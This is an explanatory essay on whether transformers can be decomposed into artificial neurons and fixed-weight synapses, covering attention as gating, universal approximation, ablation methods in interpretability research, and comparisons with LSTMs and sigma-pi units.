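# Why the transformer does not decompose into neurons and synapses, and what that means for interpreting it

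## Artificial neurons and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is a type of artificial neural network that takes in a sequence, most often a text cut into short pieces, and represents each piece as a vector (a list of numbers). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, as a replacement for networks that processed sentences one word at a time. Most large language models are now transformers, and engineers have adapted the design to images, audio and robot control.

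*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) classes transformers as "deep feed-forward artificial neural networks" with attention added, and *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) calls the transformer "a neural network component". The term "neural network" suggests many small units, the neurons, that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections, the synapses. It also suggests that people can learn how the network works by finding out what each neuron does. Whether this description fits a transformer depends on what a neuron is and what a transformer computes.

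### The artificial neuron

Baldi and Vershynin, in *The Quarks of Attention*, give a definition strict enough to check a network against. Their "Standard Model", a term they borrow from physics, covers every network built from the kind of unit that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. Such a network is a directed graph. The neurons are its nodes, and each connection runs one way, from a neuron $j$ to a neuron $i$, with a single real number $w_{ij}$ as its weight. Neuron $i$ adds up the outputs of the neurons that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and then applies a function to the sum:

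$$S_i = \sum_j w_{ij} O_j, \qquad O_i = f_i(S_i)$$

Common choices for the activation function $f_i$ are the identity, the S-shaped logistic and tanh functions, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Baldi and Vershynin ask that $f_i$ be monotone and smooth except at a few points, but they offer piecewise linear functions as an alternative class, so little hangs on the exact family. What does matter is that $f_i$ takes in one number, $S_i$, and nothing else. (They call $S_i$ the neuron's activation. Most papers on interpretability use that word for the output $O_i$.)

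Suppose three neurons with outputs 2, −1 and 0.5 feed a fourth through weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −1. The sum is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, and with a ReLU the fourth neuron outputs 0.3. If the third input rises to 1.5, the sum falls to −0.7 and the output is 0. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that a bias amounts to one more weight on an input that always equals 1. The definition therefore needs no change to include it.

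Between those two cases, the inputs changed but the weights stayed the same. In an artificial network, a synapse is the stored number $w_{ij}$. Training sets this number by repeatedly adjusting every weight to reduce the network's error on examples, and once training ends it keeps the same value for every input. In the Standard Model, a signal can be multiplied by a stored weight, but one neuron's output cannot be multiplied by another's.

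Baldi and Vershynin recall the standard result that a network with one hidden layer, a layer of neurons between input and output, can compute any function of true-or-false inputs exactly and approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as one likes. So some network of neurons could imitate a given transformer on inputs of a given length. This is a much weaker claim than saying the transformer is made of neurons, and it doesn't help someone who wants to decompose the actual transformer.

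### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose a language model receives the words "The cat sat" and computes what may come next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example, we treat each word as one token. Phuong and Hutter wrote out the rest of the computation as pseudocode for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In the formulas, every $W$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is a matrix or vector of numbers learned in training, $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$, and a hat marks a normalized vector.

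1. Embedding: the model looks up one stored vector for the token and one for its position, and adds them. $$x_t = W_e[:, \text{token}_t] + W_p[:, t]$$
2. Residual stream: this sum is the start of a running vector to which every attention layer adds an output $a_t$ and every feed-forward layer an output $m_t$, through all $L$ layers. $$x_t^{(L)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)} \right)$$
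3. Normalization: before each use, the model shifts and rescales the vector by the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of its own entries, then applies a stored scale and offset to each entry. $$\hat{x}_t = \gamma \odot \frac{x_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \beta$$
4. Query, key and value: three stored matrices turn the normalized vector into three others. $$q_t = W_q \hat{x}_t + b_q, \quad k_t = W_k \hat{x}_t + b_k, \quad v_t = W_v \hat{x}_t + b_v$$
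5. Attention scores: the dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $u$ measures how well the two match, for every $u$ up to and including $t$. $$s_{t,u} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_u}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$
6. Softmax: exponentials turn the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. $$\alpha_{t,u} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,u})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(s_{t,r})}$$
7. Weighted sum: the model mixes the value vectors in those proportions. $$c_t = \sum_{u \le t} \alpha_{t,u} v_u$$
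8. Output matrix: steps 4 to 7 run several times in parallel, in separate attention heads $h$, and stored matrices bring the heads' results back to the width of the stream. $$a_t = \sum_h W_o^h c_t^h + b_o$$
9. Residual addition: the result joins the running vector. $$x_t \leftarrow x_t + a_t$$
10. Feed-forward layer: after a fresh normalization, the vector passes through a wide row of hidden units and back, and the result again joins the stream. $$m_t = W_2\, f(W_1 \hat{x}_t + b_1) + b_2, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + m_t$$
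11. Output probabilities: after the last layer and one more normalization, a stored matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. $$p_t = \text{softmax}(W_u \hat{x}_t)$$

Steps 3 to 10 make up one layer, and each later layer repeats them with its own matrices. GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, has 96 layers. To write text, the model picks a token according to $p_t$, appends it, and starts over with the longer text.

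Attention is the unfamiliar part. In a small example with invented numbers, "sat" has a score of 0 with "The", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three value vectors are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.33), which is closest to the value of "cat". If different words came before "sat", the same stored matrices would produce different attention weights, so an attention weight is a different kind of thing from the weight of a synapse.

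Some of these details have engineering reasons. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in the query vector, because dot products of random vectors tend to grow with the number of components. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the weights. The restriction to positions up to $t$, known as the causal mask, prevents the model from using later tokens. This lets it train on every position of a text at once while predicting each token only from those before it. Phuong and Hutter explain that without position vectors, the model would treat a text as a "bag of words".

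Papers treat the output matrix differently. Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' results end to end and multiply the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products, as in step 8. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) omits the matrix from its theoretical version because including it would not let a transformer compute any more functions.

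Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Every other step processes each position separately, using the same matrices, so the same feed-forward layer processes both "cat" and "sat".

### The translation model of 2017

GPT-2 is called a "decoder-only" transformer because the original 2017 model also had an encoder. Each was a stack of six layers. The encoder processed the sentence in the source language without a causal mask, so every word could draw on every other. The decoder produced the translation token by token. Between its masked attention and its feed-forward layer, each decoder layer had an additional attention layer, which took its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder's output. GPT-2 omits the encoder and these additional attention layers.

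The smaller differences between models matter when applying a finding from one to another. Vaswani and colleagues normalized the running vector itself after each residual addition, so the plain sum in step 2 does not hold for the 2017 model. GPT-2 instead normalizes a copy of the vector before each layer. The 2017 model took its position vectors from fixed sine and cosine waves, although learned ones worked about equally well. Its activation function was a ReLU, while GPT-2 uses the GELU, a similar but smooth function that multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The base 2017 model had a stream 512 numbers wide, 8 heads per attention layer with queries of 64 numbers each, and 2,048 hidden units in each feed-forward layer.

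A larger version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The paper mainly promotes the model's speed and quality, but it also remarks that, as a "side benefit", attention "could yield more interpretable models". Its appendix shows heads that seem to follow the grammar of a sentence.

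### Interpreting a network unit by unit

Elhage and colleagues compare studying a trained transformer to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. It requires breaking the model into "human-interpretable pieces". Interpreting a network unit by unit means treating the units as those pieces. One finds which inputs activate each unit and how its activity affects the output, then follows the connections between units until the pieces add up to an explanation. The neuron picture makes this approach attractive because it provides a finite list of parts and a fixed table of the connections between them. But it also requires each part to have a job one can state, which fails if the network has superposition, meaning that it represents more features (properties of the input) in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

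To find out what makes a unit active, researchers run many texts through the model and record the unit's output. A hidden unit in a feed-forward layer has a separate activation at every token position, so they have to decide how to combine these activations. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages them over the whole text.

Finding out what the activity does takes an intervention, and the usual one is ablation: remove a component, or replace its output with a neutral value, and see what changes. In the simplest form the researcher sets the activation $a_j$ of one hidden unit to zero and leaves all the others as they are. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes the effect as a difference,

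$$\Delta = M(\text{intact model}) - M(\text{ablated model}),$$

where $M$ is a score such as accuracy. The same recipe works for an attention head or a whole layer. Testing every head separately takes one evaluation per head, which for BERT, an encoder-only transformer, means 144 of them, by the count in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that solves Sudoku-like number puzzles. Some neurons appeared to commit the model to filling one particular cell when only one digit could go there. The researchers took 1,000 boards with two such cells, ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, and measured the effect on both cells. In that cell, the correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. In the other cell, the correct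 digit's logit rose by 0.66. The second cell makes the result convincing, because general damage to the model would have hurt its predictions for both. When a task offers no such comparison, researchers can ablate randomly chosen neurons as a control, as *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) does with five random draws.

Setting a component's output to zero is a questionable way to simulate its removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is not necessarily a component's resting value, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a value the model never produces by itself can lower performance for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component may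 also disrupt relevant ones in later layers, because all later layers take their input from the residual stream. Researchers therefore often replace the component's output with its average over many inputs (mean ablation, the method in the puzzle study) or with its output on a different input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

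A large effect from ablating a component shows that the model, as it stands, needs the component, but not how the component works. *Thinking Sparks!* claims only "necessity under complete removal" for its results. A small effect is harder to interpret. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit responded to the difference between function words, such as "of" and "the", and content words. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than a thousandth of a nat. When the researchers removed the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, the error grew 148 times as much as it did for a random direction of the same length. The model did use the distinction but spread it over many units, so a search that ablated one unit at a time would have missed it.

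Each of these procedures starts from a list of units. In the Standard Model, the units are by definition the nodes of the graph. The pseudocode for GPT-2 consists of table lookups, matrix products, dot products, exponentials, averages and additions, none of which is labeled "neuron", so applying the procedures to GPT-2 first requires deciding which of these steps are neurons.

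## What it means to decompose a network into neurons and synapses

People who say that a network decomposes into neurons may be making any of three claims:

- The expressive claim is that some network of artificial neurons computes the same function as this network, or comes as close to it as one likes.
- The structural claim is that every part of this network is an artificial neuron or a connection with a fixed weight.
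- The explanatory claim is that single neurons are the parts whose roles explain what this network does.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, but they are independent enough that evidence for one can leave another untouched.

The expressive claim holds for a lookup table, but the structural claim does not. Consider a table that pairs each of 1,000 temperatures with a fan speed. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that a network with $n$ hidden neurons in a single layer can reproduce any function exactly at $n$ chosen points. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons can therefore replace the table. But the table is a list in memory, with no sums or weights.

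A network can also consist entirely of neurons and still resist explanation neuron by neuron. Suppose input $A$ is 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and input $B$ does the same for bicycles. Two hidden neurons, with the identity as their activation function, compute

$$h_1 = A + B, \qquad h_2 = A - B,$$

and an output neuron recovers $A$ as $0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2$. Every part meets the strict definition. But $h_1$ equals 1 for a dog alone and also for a bicycle alone, and $h_2$ equals 0 when the picture contains neither and also when it contains both. Neither neuron on its own settles whether there is a dog, although the two together always do. In this network, "dog" corresponds to a direction in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

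One could object that both neurons do have roles, since $h_1$ counts the objects and $h_2$ compares them. But whether a neuron has a role depends partly on the terms used to describe it. A representation is local if each concept has its own unit and distributed if each concept is a pattern over many units. Hinton (1989) pointed out in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that which of these a network has depends on the language used to describe it, and that for any network one can invent a language in which its representations are local. So the explanatory claim has little content until its defender says which terms may describe the roles. "Count" and "difference" are acceptable, but a term explains nothing if someone coins it for one hidden unit out of thousands and can define it only by listing the texts that activate that unit.

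The explanatory claim can also hold without the structural one, at least for part of a model's behavior. The transformer that solves number puzzles has attention and softmax like any other, yet the researchers could state and test what a few of its hidden units did, which was to commit the model to one cell.

### Universal approximation

The expressive claim rests on the approximation result that Baldi and Vershynin recall. Hornik and colleagues consider networks with $r$ inputs, one layer of $q$ hidden neurons and an output neuron that adds up what it receives:

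$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j \, \Psi(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron $j$, $b_j$ is its bias and $\beta_j$ is its outgoing weight. The activation function $\Psi$ must be a "squashing function", one that never decreases and runs from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right. The universal approximation theorem, in their version, is that for every continuous function $g$ of $r$ numbers, every closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs and every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a number $q$ and a choice of weights and biases for which

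$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

The result also holds for ReLU networks, even though the ReLU grows without limit and so is not a squashing function. The difference $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so two ReLU neurons can replace one squashing neuron.

The order of the proof matters here. Hornik and colleagues began with networks that multiply the outputs of hidden neurons together before adding them up. They did so because the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation, applies to families of functions in which one can multiply two members and stay inside the family. They then removed the products. Since

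$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a-b),$$

any sum of products of cosines is also a plain sum of cosines, and plain neurons can approximate a cosine. The theorem therefore holds both for networks that multiply signals and for networks that do not. Baldi and Vershynin prove a similar result for a layer of linear neurons in which each neuron's output is multiplied by the output of another neuron. Universal approximation cannot tell us which kind of network we have in front of us.

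Hornik and colleagues also state that their results do not address how many hidden neurons are needed for a given accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens. Their exact construction would use one hidden neuron for each text. The resulting network would match the transformer's output on every text but share none of its intermediate steps. The expressive claim is true of transformers in this sense, but it is equally true of other continuous functions.

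### The structural argument

The case against the structural claim starts from the strict definition of a neuron and a synapse:

1. A synapse multiplies the signal it carries by one fixed, stored number.
2. A neuron applies its function to one number, the weighted sum of its inputs.
3. Some operations in a transformer multiply two signals that the model has just computed, or apply a function to a whole vector at once.
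4. So some parts of a transformer are neither neurons nor synapses.

One exception is enough to establish the conclusion, which leaves open how much of the transformer does consist of neurons. The third premise rests on the pseudocode, where the weighted sum in attention and the softmax are the obvious exceptions. The first two premises are definitions, and a critic may prefer others.

A more interesting reply accepts the definitions and disputes what counts as a part. Let $r(s)$ be the square of $\text{ReLU}(s)$. This function takes one number, never decreases and is smooth, so the Standard Model admits it as an activation function. Then

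$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\, r(x+y) + r(-x-y) - r(x-y) - r(y-x) \,\right].$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, this gives $(25 + 0 - 1 - 0)/4 = 6$. So four hidden neurons with fixed weights can multiply two signals exactly, and every multiplication in a transformer could be treated as shorthand for four such neurons.

This imitates the transformer much more closely than a lookup table does, since it preserves the steps before and after the multiplication. But it is still an imitation. GPT-2 never computes $r(x+y)$, so researchers cannot record or ablate that neuron. The rewriting can also require many layers. Building the core operations of attention from standard neurons takes a dozen, according to *Foundations of Attention Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2022). The reply establishes a strong form of the expressive claim, that a network of neurons could replace the transformer piece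 by piece.

### Older networks under the same definition

The strict definition excludes many architectures besides transformers, so it is less likely to have been drawn up just to exclude them. It still allows some architectures that look unusual.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognizing images, apply the same small set of weights all over the image. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe a convolutional layer as a grid of neurons, with several grids, or channels, side by side. The weight between two neurons depends on their channels and on how far apart they lie, but not on where in the image the pair is. For a single channel in one dimension, this means

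$$w_{ij} = w(i - j).$$

Suppose the weights are −1 for the left neighbor and 1 for the right one, and the inputs are 2, 2, 7, 7. The outputs are 0, 5 and 0, and the 5 marks the jump from 2 to 7. Each node in the Standard Model's graph has a single output, so this counts as three neurons with identical weights rather than one neuron in three places. The three neurons have six connections but share two stored weights. The definition allows connections to have the same weight, and *Foundations of Attention Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures* counts weight sharing as part of the Standard Model, so convolution does decompose into neurons and synapses.

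The feed-forward layers of a transformer raise the same question, because the model applies each of them at every token position. If every node counts as a neuron, a layer with 2,048 hidden units contains 20,480 neurons when the text has ten tokens. In papers, "neuron 1,500" usually refers to all the copies of that unit together, so researchers have to specify whether an ablation silences the unit at one position or at all of them.

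The number of copies also grows with the text, so nobody can draw the whole graph without knowing the text's length. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own output back in, already had this property. Yang and Wang "unroll" such a network into a stack with one layer per time step, in which every layer has the same connections. The length of the input determines the number of layers, but its content doesn't change any weights, so the unrolled network still fits the definition, though loosely.

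Max-pooling does break the decomposition into neurons and synapses. Many convolutional networks use this operation to shrink an image by keeping the largest of a few neighboring outputs and discarding the rest. A neuron has to give the same output for any two inputs with the same weighted sum. With equal weights, the pairs (2, 2) and (4, 0) have the same sum, but their maxima are 2 and 4. The same problem arises with any other weights, because the pairs that share a weighted sum form a straight line, and along any straight line at least one of the two numbers grows without limit in one direction, so the maximum does too. Baldi and Vershynin place softmax outside the Standard Model by the same rule, and image classifiers used softmax to produce their final probabilities well before 2017.

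The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, breaks the rule about synapses. This recurrent design of 1997 has memory cells that carry a value from one step to the next, and gates that control how much of it survives. In the form that later became standard, a cell's value $c_t$ at step $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the candidate value $g_t$ are each the output of an ordinary neuron with a logistic or tanh activation function. But the network then multiplies these outputs by other signals, an operation that Baldi and Vershynin call gating and that the Standard Model excludes. If the cell holds 4 and the forget gate outputs 0.9, then 3.6 carries over. If the gate outputs 0.1 at the next word, only a tenth of the value carries over. One can describe $f_t$ as a signal that multiplies another signal, or as the weight of the cell's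 connection to itself, in which case the weight changes from word to word.

Gating makes some computations much shorter. A single threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum is large enough and 0 otherwise, cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The Standard Model needs a hidden layer for that. Baldi and Vershynin instead multiply the outputs of two threshold neurons that receive the same inputs. One outputs 1 when at least one input is on, and the other outputs 1 unless both are on.

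Sigma-pi units are older still. Connectionists, who modeled the mind with networks of simple units, described them in 1986. Such a unit adds up products of signals where an ordinary neuron adds up single signals. In the case of pairs, its total input is

$$S_i = \sum_{(j,k)} w_{ijk} \, O_j O_k,$$

with one stored weight for each pair of sending units $j$ and $k$. If $O_j$ is 0, then $O_k$ has no effect through that pair, and if $O_j$ is 1, $O_k$ counts at its full weight. The unit still applies its activation function to one number, so it satisfies the second premise of the structural argument. It fails the first, because what multiplies $O_k$ is $w_{ijk} O_j$, which the network computes afresh for each input. The 1986 account already pointed out that some units could in this way set the weights between others and so program the network as it ran.

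### What a looser definition can claim

The transformer was therefore not the first network to fall outside the strict definition, and a looser definition of "neuron" has historical precedent. In a 1989 survey of the field, Hinton called it a "common, simplifying assumption" that the rest of the network affects a unit through a single number, and he mentioned models with temporary weights that change quickly. If LSTMs and sigma-pi networks are neural networks, there is no good reason not to call a transformer one too.

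In *The Transformer Paradigm*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) defend a looser description of this kind. They treat each operation with adjustable numbers as a small network and let the outputs of some networks serve as the weights of others. They grant that such weights existed before the transformer, in hypernetworks (networks that generate the weights of another network) and in fast-weight designs. But they consider the transformer new because it relies on such weights in its ordinary operation while processing all the tokens in parallel and letting them affect one another. The reliance on such weights is less clearly new, since the LSTM's gates also multiply signals at every step of ordinary use. Parallel processing of the whole sequence is more likely to be a real difference.

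A looser definition still needs a limit. If a neuron can be any function of any number of inputs, then an entire transformer is one neuron, and the claim that it consists of neurons is true but useless. Anyone defending a looser definition therefore has to list the permitted parts. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) lists three types of small network, whose weights may come from training or from the current input. With such a list, one can check whether the transformer consists of those parts.

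Neurons under the strict definition are also easier to interpret, because the stored weights are a complete wiring diagram. A negative weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $i$ means that $k$ inhibits $i$ whatever the input. The looser definition loses this property. In a sigma-pi unit with a stored weight of 2 on the pair $(j, k)$, the effect of $k$ on $i$ is $2 O_j$ per unit of signal, which is positive when $O_j$ is 1, zero when $O_j$ is 0 and negative when $O_j$ is −1. A researcher cannot tell from the stored weights alone whether $k$ excites or inhibits $i$, and has to run the network on a particular input to find out.

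## Attention: connection weights computed from the input

Most of the arithmetic in an attention layer uses stored numbers and fits the strict definition of neurons and synapses. The exceptions are two multiplications between numbers the layer has just computed from the text. The layer multiplies a query by a key to get a score, and it multiplies a value by a number derived from the scores to get its output.

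### From fixed projections to computed weights

Baldi and Vershynin trace the terms "query", "key" and "value" to databases. In a database of drivers, the license number can be the key and the rest of the record the value. A query retrieves the record whose key matches it exactly. In attention, every key matches the query to some degree, and the head mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

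The steps that produce these vectors are ordinary layers of neurons. One component of a query is

$$q_{t,a} = \sum_b (W_q)_{ab}\, \hat{x}_{t,b} + (b_q)_a,$$

which is a neuron with the identity as its activation function. In the base model of 2017, the queries of one attention layer take 512 such neurons at every position, with as many again for the keys and for the values. The output matrix $W_o$ is also a layer of linear neurons.

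The scores are different. If we leave out the biases and write the query and key in terms of the vectors they come from, the score is

$$s_{t,u} = \frac{\hat{x}_t^\top W_q^\top W_k\, \hat{x}_u}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_{a,b} M_{ab}\, \hat{x}_{t,a}\, \hat{x}_{u,b}, \qquad M = \frac{W_q^\top W_k}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Training fixes the matrix $M$, but each of its entries multiplies a product of two signals, as in a sigma-pi unit.

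An attention layer could get its scores without this multiplication. In an older method called additive attention, ordinary neurons compute the score, using a feed-forward network with one hidden layer that takes the query and the key as input. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because they run much faster and take less memory in practice. They note that the two methods perform about equally well when the query vectors have few dimensions.

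The multiplication at the output is harder to avoid, because the purpose of attention is to let the text determine how much of each value gets through. One component of the weighted sum is

$$c_{t,a} = \sum_u \alpha_{t,u}\, v_{u,a}.$$

This has the form of a neuron's weighted sum, with $\alpha_{t,u}$ in place of the stored weight. The attention weights change with the text, but if a researcher froze them at their values for one text, this step would be a layer of linear neurons.

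### A head with one number per position

The smallest useful example has one number at each position, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a head whose query, key and value all equal that number. Position 2 attends to both positions. Its scores are $x_2 x_1$ and $x_2 x_2$, so the attention weight on position 1 is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{x_1 x_2}}{e^{x_1 x_2} + e^{x_2^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{x_2(x_2 - x_1)}}$$

and the output is $y(x_1, x_2) = \alpha x_1 + (1 - \alpha) x_2$. With $x_1$ held at 1, different values of $x_2$ give these results:

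| $x_2$ | Score of position 1 | Score of position 2 | Weight on $x_1$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.119 | −0.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.119 | 1.881 |

When $x_2$ goes from 0 to 2, the weight on $x_1$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.119, although $x_1$ and all the stored numbers stay the same.

An attention weight also differs from a synaptic weight in that it doesn't by itself determine how a change in the input affects the output. In a linear neuron, a weight of 0.119 means that raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.0119. In this head, $x_1$ has an attention weight of 0.119 when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 2, but raising $x_1$ to 1.1 lowers the output from 1.881 to 1.872. This happens because $x_1$ is both a value and a key. Raising it makes position 1 a better match for the query, which shifts weight away from the larger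 number at position 2.

No single neuron can compute $y$. Suppose one did, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, a bias $b$ and some function $f$, so that

$$y(x_1, x_2) = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b) \quad \text{for all } x_1 \text{ and } x_2.$$

If both positions hold the same number $c$, any average of the two is $c$, whatever the attention weights are. Therefore

$$f\big((w_1 + w_2)c + b\big) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

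The sum $w_1 + w_2$ cannot be zero, because the left side would then be the same for every $c$. Call it $w$. As $c$ runs through all the real numbers, so does $z = wc + b$, and the equation becomes $f(z) = (z - b)/w$. So $f$ is a straight line, and the neuron's output is

$$y(x_1, x_2) = \frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2}{w},$$

a linear average whose two fixed weights add up to 1. For such an average, $y(1,0) + y(0,1)$ must equal 1. But the head gives $y(1,0) = 0.5$ and $y(0,1) = 0.731$, which add up to 1.231. The proof places no conditions on $f$ except that it takes one number, so a more exotic activation function would not help.

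The proof does not rule out approximating $y$ with many neurons. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough hidden layer can come as close to $y$ as one likes, as long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay within bounds. The proof also does not rule out that some heads behave like neurons. If training had set a head's query matrix and bias to zero, every score would be 0 and the head would give all available positions equal weight, which a linear neuron can also do. How much a head differs from a neuron depends on how much its scores vary with the text.

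The step $y(c,c) = c$ also shows a practical limitation of attention. The weights always add up to 1, so a head that receives the same value from every token must output that value, however poorly the keys match the query. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a remedy that Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the token that supplies the query, and multiplies the head's output by it. Yang and Wang similarly contrast attention, whose multipliers share a fixed total, with gating, which can open or close every channel at once. The remedy adds gating to attention, and with it one more multiplication of signals.

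### Baldi and Vershynin's classification

If attention lies outside the Standard Model, one would like to know how little has to be added to take it in. Baldi and Vershynin list the ways in which one part of a network can control another. A network of standard neurons contains three kinds of quantity, namely weights $w$, summed inputs $S$ and outputs $O$. Any of them could do the controlling, any could be its target, and the two could combine by addition or by multiplication, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ possible interactions. Baldi and Vershynin then assume that the controlling signal is always the output $O_j$ of some neuron, as it is in current attention models. Six possibilities remain:

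| Target | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Summed input of neuron $i$ | $S_i + O_j$ (multiplexing) | $S_i O_j$ (activation gating) |
| Output of neuron $i$ | $O_i + O_j$ | $O_i O_j$ (output gating) |
| Weight from $i$ to $k$ | $w_{ki} + O_j$ | $w_{ki} O_j$ (synaptic gating) |

Multiplexing requires nothing new, since $O_j$ is just another input to the neuron. $O_j$ can still control the neuron, because a large negative input turns a ReLU neuron off. An ordinary linear neuron can add $O_j$ to another neuron's output, so Baldi and Vershynin drop this case. Adding $O_j$ to a weight sends $(w_{ki} + O_j)O_i$ to neuron $k$, which contains the product $O_i O_j$, so this case belongs with gating. Activation gating is equivalent to multiplying every signal entering neuron $i$ by $O_j$, so output gating covers it. This leaves multiplexing, output gating and synaptic gating as the three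 main mechanisms.

Output gating and synaptic gating both deliver $w_{ki} O_i O_j$ to neuron $k$, but output gating also changes what neuron $i$ sends to every other neuron it connects to. Suppose neuron $i$ outputs 3 and feeds neuron $k$ through a weight of 2 and neuron $l$ through a weight of 1, and the gating neuron $j$ outputs 0.5. Output gating cuts the output of neuron $i$ to 1.5, so $k$ receives 3 and $l$ receives 1.5. Synaptic gating of the connection to $k$ also gives $k$ an input of 3, but $l$ still receives 3. Synaptic gating is more precise, but a physical network would need a gating wire for every connection instead of one for every neuron.

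In their account of the transformer, output gating computes the dot products of queries and keys, and synaptic gating computes the outputs. Without a causal mask, one head processing $n$ positions with $m$ numbers per query needs $mn^2$ output gatings and $n^2$ synaptic gatings. For ten tokens and 64 numbers per query, that is 6,400 output gatings and 100 synaptic gatings.

"Synaptic gating" is a good name for the output step. The value $v_u$ goes to many positions, and each scales it by its own attention weight, so the multiplier belongs to a connection rather than to the neurons that produce $v_u$. The label for the dot products is more arbitrary. A query is also multiplied by a different key for each score, and Baldi and Vershynin point out that synaptic gating could compute the same dot products. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent and differ only in the wiring a physical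 network would need.

Both kinds of gating are "proper extensions" of the Standard Model, but the model still covers some gated neurons. A linear neuron and a threshold neuron with the same weights have the same sum $S$. Multiplying their outputs gives $S$ when $S$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This is a ReLU, which is in the model because it depends only on $S$. Gated neurons fall outside the model when the two signals depend on different sums, as a query and a key do, though there are exceptions such as $e^{S_1} e^{S_2} = e^{S_1 + S_2}$.

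### What gating adds in capacity

Networks of standard neurons can already approximate any continuous function, so Baldi and Vershynin look for the benefit of gating in a network's capacity, which is the number of bits needed to single out one function among all those the network can compute as its weights vary. With two true-or-false inputs, there are 16 possible functions. A threshold neuron can compute 14 of them, all except "exactly one input is on" and its opposite, so its capacity is $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits.

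A threshold neuron with a large number $n$ of inputs has a capacity of about $n^2$ bits. Baldi and Vershynin prove that gating its output with a second threshold neuron that has the same inputs raises the capacity to about $2n^2$ bits. With 100 inputs, the capacity rises from roughly 10,000 bits to roughly 20,000, while the number of weights rises from 100 to 200. The gating neuron's weights thus add about as much capacity as the first neuron's. They cannot add more, because the capacity of the pair is at most the sum of the two separate capacities.

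The proof that the capacity doubles uses multiplexing, in which one of the $n$ inputs acts as a switch. With suitable weights, the gated pair computes a function $f$ of the other $n-1$ inputs when the switch is off and an unrelated function $g$ when it is on. Since $f$ and $g$ can be any two threshold functions, the number of functions available to the pair is at least the square of the number available to one neuron with $n-1$ inputs. Capacity is the logarithm of the number of available functions, so the pair has at least twice the capacity of that neuron.

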